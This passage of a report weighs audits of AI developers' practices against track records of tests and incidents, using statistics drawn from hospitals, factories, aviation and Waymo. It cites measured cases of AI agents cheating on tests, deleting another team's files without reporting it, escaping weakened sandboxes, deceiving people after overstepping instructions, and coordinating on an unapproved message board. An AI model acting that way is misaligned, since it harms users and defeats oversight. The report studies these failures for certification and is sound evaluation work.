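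More careful reviews are also fairly positive. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. The favourable results on deaths all came from two schemes, one American and one Danish. In some of those studies, patients were less likely to die at hospitals that complied more fully, a difference that a pass-or-fail result would have hidden. *Hospital accreditation*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that 10 of the 17 reviews proposed a positive link between accreditation and effective care, while several could reach no conclusion.

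Following the same hospitals over time is a stronger design, because a hospital's wealth and size change slowly. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* did this with a comparison group. One measure of bloodstream infections improved after accreditation, but the paper found no significant overall gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital may have risen. The rise remains unexplained. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, but that would not easily explain why deaths from heart attacks also rose, since those patients are severely ill to begin with.

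The choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and with 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

### Safety certificates in factories

The certificates most similar to ISO 42001 are those for other management systems. One of them, OHSAS 18001, covered workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. OHSAS 18001 required a company to have certain procedures but set no limit on the number of injuries.

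Certified factories could have fewer injuries because safer factories apply for certificates (selection) or because certification makes factories safer (effect). Suppose factories that never apply average 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and those about to apply average 4. After certification, the applicants' rate falls to 3.2, while the rate at similar factories that also started at 4 but didn't apply stays the same. Certified factories now have 1.8 fewer injuries per 100 workers than factories that never apply. Selection accounts for 1.0 of that difference and certification for 0.8, which is 20% of the applicants' original rate.

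Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual US workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about as likely to apply, and compared how each group changed. Certification cut the total number of injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%.

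This is probably the best evidence that a certificate based on procedures can improve results. BSI, which sells such certificates, somewhat overstates its strength by describing research on roughly 300 certified workplaces as conclusive proof. Matching can't separate the effect of a certificate from that of a better safety manager hired in the year the factory applied. Other research partly agrees. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations whose parts depended closely on each other, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

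A more general certificate had less effect on safety. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, a quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted it grew faster and were less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't mainly about injuries, so this is only weak evidence against it, but it suggests that a management standard has little benefit outside the area it covers.

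A certifier's forecast is equally useful whether certification makes companies safer or safer companies choose to get certified, because a buyer who wants a safe supplier doesn't care why the supplier is safe. But if big customers start to insist on a certificate, careless companies will get one too, and certified companies may no longer be safer than others. In some environmental programmes, members did worse than non-members.

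A 20% effect is also of limited help in choosing between companies. Suppose half of all factories have a certificate, and average 4 injuries per 100 workers against 5 at the others, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group. The certificate then explains a variance of 0.25 out of a total of 6.5, so its R² is about 0.04. A government might well require a certificate that prevents one injury in five, but a buyer who chose a certified factory over an uncertified one would often pick the more dangerous of the two.

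### Aircraft software

Aviation relies on documented practice more than almost any other industry, and its safety record is excellent. The standard for software on airliners is DO-178C, published in December 2011. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* calls the changes to the core of the previous version, DO-178B, "relatively modest", so evidence about DO-178B should mostly still apply.

Under the standard that Rushby (2011) describes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, software whose failure could bring down an aircraft is Level A. Its developers must meet 66 objectives, which include plans, reviews and tests that trace back to written requirements. Level B, for the next most serious failures, has 65 objectives, and Level D has 28. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can test software for that long,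 so regulators rely on how engineers built and checked it. Rushby points out that the objectives concern whether software is correct, while the target concerns how often it fails, and that the standard doesn't explain why more evidence of correctness should guarantee a lower failure rate.

The aviation software standard DO-178B is used to check that code meets its requirements, and it seems to work well for that. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no fatal loss of a passenger flight had been attributed to software failure. But Daniels also noted that in most recorded incidents the software did what its requirements said, and the requirements were unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that followed in 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as specified.

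Daniels admires the standard but complains that nobody has published data on whether it works or which parts of it matter. There is little evidence to go on, but the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a comparison of software at Level A, the top level, and Level B that found no discernible difference in the number of remaining defects, some of them serious. The main extra requirement at Level A was an expensive form of test coverage. Daniels proposes an experiment in which teams would check the same open-source program to each level in turn and count the defects found for the effort spent. An AI certifier could copy this quite cheaply by having one team run basic checks on a model and another run everything in the proposed standard, then comparing the failures each finds.

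The council, which advises the American government, concluded that there was "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". Its clearest example is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of software. Microsoft spent millions of dollars and about three years getting Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. For Windows Server 2003, the company analysed likely attacks and used tools that search code for errors. In use, this version had about half as many critical vulnerabilities as Windows 2000, even before it had undergone any Common Criteria evaluation. A member of the council's committee had taken part in this work at Microsoft. Common Criteria evaluators mostly examined documents and security features such as access controls, but attackers can exploit a mistake anywhere in the code.

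The National Research Council wanted developers to state exactly what their software would do and under what conditions, and to support the claim with tests, analysis of the program and records of how they built it. It found that process had a smaller but essential role in making the other evidence credible. Records can prove, for example, that the software on sale is the software that passed the tests. This is probably the best use of documentation for AI as well. The analysis is harder to apply to AI, because the council had in mind methods such as proving that code is correct, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

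Rushby argues that DO-178B seems to work because of the industry around it as well as its contents. Investigators study every accident, and their findings feed into later standards. Airliners are fairly similar, and big changes come 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep up. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have a long history of taking safety seriously. The National Research Council likewise thinks that much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the safety culture it encourages. AI also has few leading developers, but its products change within months and it has no comparable system for investigating failures. An AI company could therefore adopt equally strict documentation requirements and benefit much less from them.

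### Scores for AI developers

No published study appears to compare AI developers' governance or transparency scores with the incidents their systems later caused, though plenty of scores are available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much developers disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But 55 of the 2025 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. Their scores for involving external auditors range from 0% to 90%, so a comparison with incidents wouldn't be hampered by the lack of variation that hid the effect of beta blockers.

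*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes closest to testing whether good documented practice predicts good results. It compares governance and transparency scores for ten models with measures of behaviour, such as how well each model resists repeated attempts to make it misbehave. Some open-weight models resisted better than all four closed models, while the governance scores showed a different pattern. This gives some reason to doubt that governance scores predict robustness, but the evidence is weak because the paper presents the comparison as an illustration and 13 of its 70 basic figures are estimates.

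The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades nine developers separately on governance and on "current harms". Converting the letters to numbers on the index's own scale gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the two grades. The R² is 0.59, ten times what Bradley and colleagues found for hospitals. But both grades come from the same index, so a good general impression of a company could easily raise both. The correlation also depends heavily on xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which each got an F for governance and a D- or F for current harms. Without them, it falls to about 0.57.

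Measured results have problems too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the way testers score a model's answers changes its safety rating more than the choice of questions does, and that rankings in the middle of the field are unstable. A company-wide score, such as Google's governance grade, also cannot predict differences between a company's models, such as the wide gap between Google's two models in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

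### Why six developers cannot settle it

Suppose a certifier collects perfect data on six leading developers, with one score each for practice and one for results, and finds a correlation of r. The usual test of whether r could be due to chance calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

where n is the number of developers. With six developers, t must exceed 2.776 to be significant at the 5% level, which means that r must exceed about 0.81. The practice score would have to explain about 66% of the differences in results. In hospitals, the figure was 6%.

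The 0.57 for the six developers in the safety index therefore falls well short. Even a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the practice could be harmful, useless or nearly decisive. If practice explained 25% of the differences in results, it would be a valuable proxy, but a study of six developers would detect the relationship only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship as weak as the one in heart-attack care, the certifier would need around 130 frontier developers, more than exist now and possibly more than ever will.

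Testing more models from the same companies makes each developer's results more reliable, but there are still only six practice scores to compare them with. Checking more practices makes a false finding more likely. If a certifier checks ten practices that are unrelated to each other and have no effect on results, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

Studying changes over time is more promising. When a developer adopts a practice, an assessor can test its models on the same tasks before and after, and compare the change with any change at developers that didn't adopt it, much as Viswanathan and colleagues did with factories. Several such comparisons at different companies would add up to useful evidence. The evidence would be better still if a few developers agreed to adopt a new practice in random order, because a company that chooses its own timing may adopt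 it just after a bad incident, when its results would probably have improved anyway.

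## What a track record of tests and incidents can show

If documented practice predicts results as weakly for AI developers as it does for hospitals, developer B, which has a poor audit and a good record, seems the safer choice. But B's record may also be weak evidence, depending on how many independent observations its tests provide. That number is often far smaller than the number of tests.

### Counting deaths and counting treatments

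Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how long it takes to tell a good hospital from a bad one. They imagined two British hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year, with identical patients, ambulances and record-keeping, so that only the treatment differs. Trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors save lives. Mant and Hicks estimated that 30% of patients would die at a hospital that used none of these treatments, and 14% at a hospital that used them all fully.

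Suppose one hospital uses none of these treatments and another uses them 31% as much as it could, which lowers its death rate to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths, an observer needs 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of data. Detecting the difference in treatment takes only 27 patients from each, or about three weeks. The advantage of measuring treatment grows as the difference in death rates shrinks. Distinguishing a death rate of 30% from one of 29% would take 73 years, while detecting the corresponding difference in treatment would take four months.

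A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed from each hospital, for an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives about 1,250 cases, close to Mant and Hicks's figure. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap requires about four times as many cases. The two hospitals differ by 31 percentage points in their treatment rates but only 5 in their death rates, because most patients survive without the drugs and some die despite them.

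All this assumes that the treatments work. The 27 patients show only that the two hospitals treat people differently, and inferring a difference in deaths from that requires the earlier trials. Mant and Hicks say that checking a practice is inappropriate without such evidence, and few AI developers' practices have it. They also concede that they left out factors such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team, which would affect the death rate but not a count of prescriptions.

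Real clinics have the same trouble with small numbers. *Evaluation of Reliability and Correlations of Quality Measures in Cancer Care* (Keating, Cleveland and colleagues, 2021) pooled five years of American Medicare data and calculated each measure's reliability, or how much of its variation is real. It treated anything under 0.75 as inadequate. For one-year survival from lung cancer, the median-sized clinic had 60 patients and a reliability of 0.27. By the paper's formula, that clinic would need about 490 patients to reach 0.75, or some forty years' worth.

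Checks on practice did better, but by less than Mant and Hicks would suggest. Only 3 of 23 such measures reached 0.75 at the clinic of median size. One of the weaker measures was whether lung cancer patients started chemotherapy within 60 days of surgery. Few patients were eligible, and the middle half of clinics all treated 86% to 90% of them on time. As with beta blockers in American hospitals, that left little difference to detect, much less than between the two imaginary hospitals.

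### The rule of three

A buyer often wants to know that failures are rare, rather than which of two developers has fewer. Suppose an assessor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

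For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 100, and it takes 30,000 to put it below 1 in 10,000. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, 30,000 trials would produce no failures at most one time in twenty.

One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. An assessor who sees one failure therefore needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

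A thousand copies of an AI agent can finish 30,000 ten-minute trials in five hours. It's much harder to find 30,000 tasks that are different enough to count as independent and similar enough to what customers do, and then to check every result. Checkers also miss some failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases. If a checker catches only 80% of failures, the assessor needs 37,500 trials with no detected failures instead of 30,000.

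### Failures too rare to test for

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether testing could show that software meets the aviation target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure. That is roughly 340,000 years on one machine, or more than three centuries on a thousand machines.

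They also calculated that, for someone who starts with no particular opinion about the software, t hours without a failure give a probability of t/(t + s) that the next s hours will be failure-free too. After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is only 50%. The same formula works for tasks. If an AI agent has completed a million test tasks without a failure and customers then give it ten million, the chance that it completes those without a failure is 1/11, or about 9%. Popular AI products typically get far more use than testing.

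Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good history with similar software, can justify more confidence before testing begins. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that for targets this strict, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that earlier evidence, and nobody had evidence strong enough. Their argument applies at least as well to AI. An assessor can reasonably certify that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks, but no feasible number of tests could support a claim that it will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion tasks.

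### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars are the best example of a track record that grew large enough to settle a question, though in 2016 that seemed unlikely. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles (the rule of three again). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

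Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total had been 127 million nine months earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Paying customers made this possible, since a fleet that earns money can drive much further than a test fleet. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would still need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

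The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 180 injury crashes but only about three serious ones. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

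Waymo's 271 million miles are not quite enough to prove from deaths alone that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than the average American driver. If none of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three puts Waymo's rate of fatal crashes below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure that RAND used. If one of them was fatal, the limit rises to about 1.7. Waymo's rate is very likely lower than the human one, but this is an inference from the serious injuries.

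Splitting the record by city weakens it further. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, an apparent 100% reduction, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, in which human drivers would have had about two. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles for Waymo's Atlanta rate, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, so the upper limit is about a third of the human rate there.

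Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but it must report the underlying crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

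A track record is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has mapped in advance. Waymo itself notes that the cities where it operates get little snow, and that the human drivers it compares its cars with include drunk ones. It would prefer to compare them with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. An AI developer's record has similar limits. For example, good results on programming tasks are weak evidence that a model gives good medical advice.

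The way Waymo uses its crash record may be more useful to a certifier than the figures themselves. The company relies on a safety case, rather than crash data, to decide whether new software is ready for the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the software poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo then uses the crash data to check whether this process has been working. The process can cover software that has never driven, and the record gives outsiders a reason to trust the process. AI developers write similar documents but have no comparable record to check them against.

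### Incidents without a denominator

Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven, but there is usually no such measure of use for AI developers' incidents. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from websites where programmers and researchers post, and a language model sorted them by type and severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project's summary, lists 121 of them as severe and 1,468 as causing no real damage. The reports are unverified. Even if every one were accurate, a developer with twice as many reports as its rival could have twice as many users, or users who complain more.

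METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more careful, but it doesn't give an incident rate either. METR picked its cases from three sources, including its own tests, and left out some of the cheating it had found. The list does show what kinds of failure happen. In 25 cases, for example, an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in those cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A certifier can use the list to decide what to test for, but not to rank developers.

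To turn incidents into a track record, a certifier would need to know how many tasks each developer's systems performed, preferably by type of task. Developers have much of this information in their usage logs. They would also have to report incidents using a common definition, as robotaxi companies do.

### Many tests of one model

When an assessor runs a model on 10,000 independent tasks, the results are 10,000 observations of that model but far fewer of its developer, because anything unusual about the model affects every run. If a quirk of training made the model prone to cheating, the results will make the developer look worse than it is, and another 10,000 runs of the same model won't correct that.

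The "effective sample size" is the number of independent observations that a set of related ones is worth. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two runs of the same model. The variance of the average of n runs is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of m independent runs would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

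m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 runs and a ρ of 0.05, the denominator is about 501 and m is about 20. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and stops there, so extra runs soon become almost useless for judging the developer:

| Runs of one model | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5 |

Spreading the runs over several models is much better. With a ρ of 0.05, 100 runs on each of five models are equivalent to about 84 independent observations, four times as many as 10,000 runs on one model. This assumes that the five models differ as much as a developer's successive models usually do, since five slightly adjusted copies of one model would provide little more information than one copy.

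Nobody has published a good estimate of ρ for AI developers, and it probably varies a lot. The three OpenAI models that cheated in 11% to 14% of the British institute's hacking tests differed by no more than chance would explain, so OpenAI's ρ could be zero. Google's models differed much more. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those rates imply a ρ of very roughly 0.4. At that value, any number of runs of one Google model would count as only two or three independent observations of Google.

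Runs can also be related because the agents influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment that put AI agents into networks of 256, in which neighbours could see each other's work. Of the agents with a neighbour that cheated, 44% cheated too, compared with 2% of the others. A certifier who counted each agent separately would greatly overestimate how much evidence one network provides. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so the attack is closer to one very serious observation than to 1,200 separate ones.

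The wording of a test's instructions can also shift the results of many models at once. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. If only one of two assessors explicitly forbids cheating, the rates they report can differ by a factor of about four even when the developers they assess do not differ.

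### What 25 scenarios can distinguish

Gray Swan's tracker is among the best public evidence of how often AI agents cheat. It covers 20 models, and its test questions are private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the agent's job was to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

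OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1%, about five times as high. Telling these two rates apart takes about 340 independent runs of each model, by the formula from the hospital example. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats of the same scenario are not independent, and there are only 25 scenarios.

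The score is the average over those scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never elsewhere, would score 0.8%. The entire gap between Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from how they handle a single situation. How much the gap matters would then depend on how common that situation is in real work.

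The published uncertainty is consistent with this. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is the usual 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would produce one this wide. With 140 runs of each model, the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% would fall slightly short of statistical significance. Giving both models the same scenarios makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because the difficulty of each scenario affects both. A certifier shouldn't prefer OpenAI to Anthropic on this evidence alone.

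Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fewer than ten independent observations of each model would be enough to tell those rates apart, so the difference is real, at least for scenarios like these. The tracker is therefore better evidence that Google's models differ from each other than of how the two leading developers rank. It also offers some evidence that the developer matters, since the seven models with the lowest scores all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon.

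A good record on one kind of failure may not carry over to another. Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant. A certifier has to decide which failures the certificate covers before counting any, because that choice can change how developers rank.

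### When the model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model can behave very differently from the old one. Anthropic tested how often its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model may recognise more often that it is in a test, which could explain some of the fall. But in Gray Swan's results, cheating, a different failure, also fell, from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

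Pooling results from before and after such a change gives a misleading average. If an assessor had 9,000 runs of Mythos 5 and 1,000 of Mythos 5.2 at these rates, the combined figure would be about 35%, more than ten times the current rate. Pooling can just as easily make a bad model look good, when the company that releases it has thousands of earlier successes in its record.

It's possible to calculate how much an old record is worth. As an estimate of the new model's failure rate, the old model's average has two sources of error. One is chance, with a variance of σ²/n, which shrinks as the number of old runs grows. The other is the change between models. Call its typical size τ (tau), so that it adds a variance of τ², which doesn't shrink however many old runs there are. If σ² is similar for both models, n old runs are worth

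n / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

runs of the new model, which can never exceed σ²/τ².

At a failure rate of around 4%, σ² is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. If the rate typically moves by 2 percentage points from one model to the next, τ² is 0.0004, and even a million old runs are worth no more than about 96 new ones. If it typically moves by 10 points, as it did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, those million runs are worth about four. If changes as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were typical, the entire old record would be worth less than one new run.

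A certifier who wants to know about an existing model should test that model. A few hundred new runs cost little and will usually be better evidence than any amount of history. The history still helps in choosing the tests, since a new model may well fail where the old one did. Anthropic's results also show what the company's next model looks like after a bad result. One good response doesn't prove much, but a developer that has fixed five problems in a row is more likely to fix the next one than a developer that has fixed none.

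A certificate for a developer is harder, because it also covers models that nobody can test yet. Suppose assessors have run 10,000 independent tests on each of developer B's last four models and found failure rates of 2, 3, 5 and 4 per 1,000 tasks. They can estimate the latest model's rate quite precisely, at between about 3 and 5 per 1,000. But for predicting the next model's rate, the 40,000 tests provide only four observations, one for each model. The average is 3.5, and if B's models keep varying as they have, a 95% prediction interval runs from zero to about 8 failures per 1,000. A million more tests of the same four models would narrow that range only slightly.

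## When the track record should outweigh the proxy

A certifier that has both an audit result and a track record can predict a failure rate from the audit, estimate the same rate from the record, and take a weighted average of the two. Insurers and hospital researchers already use a short calculation to set the weights. It gives the number of observations a record needs before it should count for more than the audit, provided the certifier knows how much developers' failure rates differ and how much of that difference the audit predicts.

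### The weighting formula

The best estimate of a developer's failure rate is

w × observed rate + (1 − w) × rate predicted by the proxy,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both rates contain errors. Chance gives the observed rate a variance of v/n, where v is the chance variance of one observation and n is the number of independent observations. The predicted rate is wrong because developers with the same audit result still differ from each other. Call the variance of those remaining differences u. More testing does nothing to reduce it.

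Luck in the tests has no connection with whatever the audit missed, so the expected squared error of the weighted average is

w² × v/n + (1 − w)² × u.

This is smallest when w = u / (u + v/n). Multiplying the top and bottom by n/u gives

w = n / (n + k), where k = v/u.

So k is the chance variance of one observation divided by the variance between developers that the proxy leaves unexplained. It is also the crossover number, since w is one half when n equals k. The average then has half the expected squared error of either rate alone. As the record grows, w approaches 1 but never reaches it.

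A better proxy raises the crossover number. If developers' true failure rates have a variance of s² and the proxy explains a share R² of it, then u = (1 − R²)s², and

k = v / [(1 − R²)s²].

A proxy raises k only slightly unless it is very good. Compared with a useless proxy, one with an R² of 0.06 (the figure for heart-attack care) raises k by 6%. An R² of 0.25 raises it by a third, and an R² of 0.5 doubles it. The spread between developers usually matters more, because k depends on its square. If developers differ half as much, the record needs four times as many observations to get the same weight.

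Insurers face the same problem when they set a premium for a firm with a short claims history. OpenActTexts' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, part of an actuarial textbook, describes how they take a weighted average of the firm's own losses and the rate for its class. The weight on the firm's own losses is the same n / (n + k), which actuaries call "credibility".

### The Leapfrog measure

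The best-tested use of the formula to judge quality comes from surgery. Hospitals told the Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large American buyers of health care, how many times they had performed each of several risky operations and how many of the patients had died. It wasn't clear whether a patient should prefer a hospital with few operations and few deaths or one with many of both. The choice between developers A and B is much the same.

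Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2009) combined the two figures in *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital*. Their proxy was volume, the number of operations a hospital did, because hospitals that do an operation more often tend to lose fewer patients. They used Medicare records for 2003 and 2004 to calculate the expected death rate at each volume, then averaged it with the hospital's observed death rate using the formula above. Leapfrog adopted the measure for its 2008 standards.

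Their worked example is a hospital that repaired 80 abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings of the body's main artery, and lost eight patients. Its observed death rate is 10%, and its volume predicts 4%. With a weight of 0.15 on the observed rate, the combined estimate is

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 4% = 4.9%.

The arithmetic is right, but the weight of 0.15 is probably too low, because it is the average for aneurysm repair and the average hospital did only 26 repairs. If 0.15 is typical at that volume, a hospital with 80 repairs should get at least 0.35, which would raise the estimate to 6.1% or more. An earlier report on the measure, *Composite Measures for Predicting Hospital Mortality with Surgery* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2008), gives a weight of 0.30 to a hospital with just 40 repairs. A certifier that gave every developer the average weight would make the same mistake,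 ignoring much of what it knew about developers with long records.

To test the measure, Dimick and colleagues ranked hospitals on their 2003–04 figures and looked at deaths in the next two years. The last three columns of the table show the odds of dying in the worst-ranked quarter of hospitals divided by the odds in the best-ranked quarter. A ratio of 1 means the ranking did not predict deaths.

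| Operation | Average cases per hospital | Average weight on observed deaths | Ranked by volume | Ranked by observed deaths | Ranked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening coronary arteries by catheter | 409 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| Coronary bypass | 207 | 0.51 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| Aortic valve replacement | 55 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| Aneurysm repair | 26 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
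| Pancreatic cancer surgery | 6 | 0.22 | 3.93 | 1.36 | 4.23 |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 4 | 0.16 | 2.89 | 0.90 | 2.71 |

The combined measure did best for five of the six operations, though for bypass surgery it was hardly better than observed deaths alone. For oesophageal surgery, volume alone did about as well as the combined measure. The main advantage of combining the two is that a certifier doesn't need to know beforehand which kind of evidence is better. Observed deaths were the better guide for bypass surgery and volume was far better for pancreatic surgery, but the combined measure came close to or beat the better one for every operation.

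The results for oesophageal surgery show how a short, clean record can mislead. In the quarter of hospitals with the lowest observed death rates, 11.5% of later patients died, compared with 10.5% in the quarter with the highest. The likely reason is that the first group was full of hospitals that did few operations, which tend to be more dangerous. A hospital with only four patients and a true death rate of 10% has about a two-in-three chance of having no deaths. An AI developer with no failures in a handful of tests deserves about as much confidence as a hospital with no deaths among four patients.

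Leapfrog's results for 2013 still included predicted survival rates. Fierce Healthcare's *US hospitals survival rates vary widely for high risk surgeries* reports that these ranged from 81% to 100% for pancreas removal in a survey of 1,500 hospitals. Since 2018 the group has also told the public whether hospitals meet minimum volumes for eight operations (The Leapfrog Group, *U.S. Hospitals Show Improvements in Meeting Surgical Safety Standards but Major Deficiencies*), which tests only the proxy.

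### Why average weights don't give a crossover number

The table's averages don't give the crossover number when hospitals differ in size, because w rises quickly at first and then levels off as cases increase. For example, bypass surgery has an average weight of 0.51 at an average of 207 cases, but that doesn't mean its crossover number is about 200.

Suppose k is really 20, nine hospitals do 2 operations each, and a tenth hospital does 40. The nine small hospitals each get a weight of 0.09 and the large one gets 0.67. Working backwards from the average weight (about 0.15) and the average caseload (5.8) gives a k of 33 instead of 20. The real caseloads were also very uneven, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8 for oesophageal surgery, so working backwards gives at best an upper limit on k.

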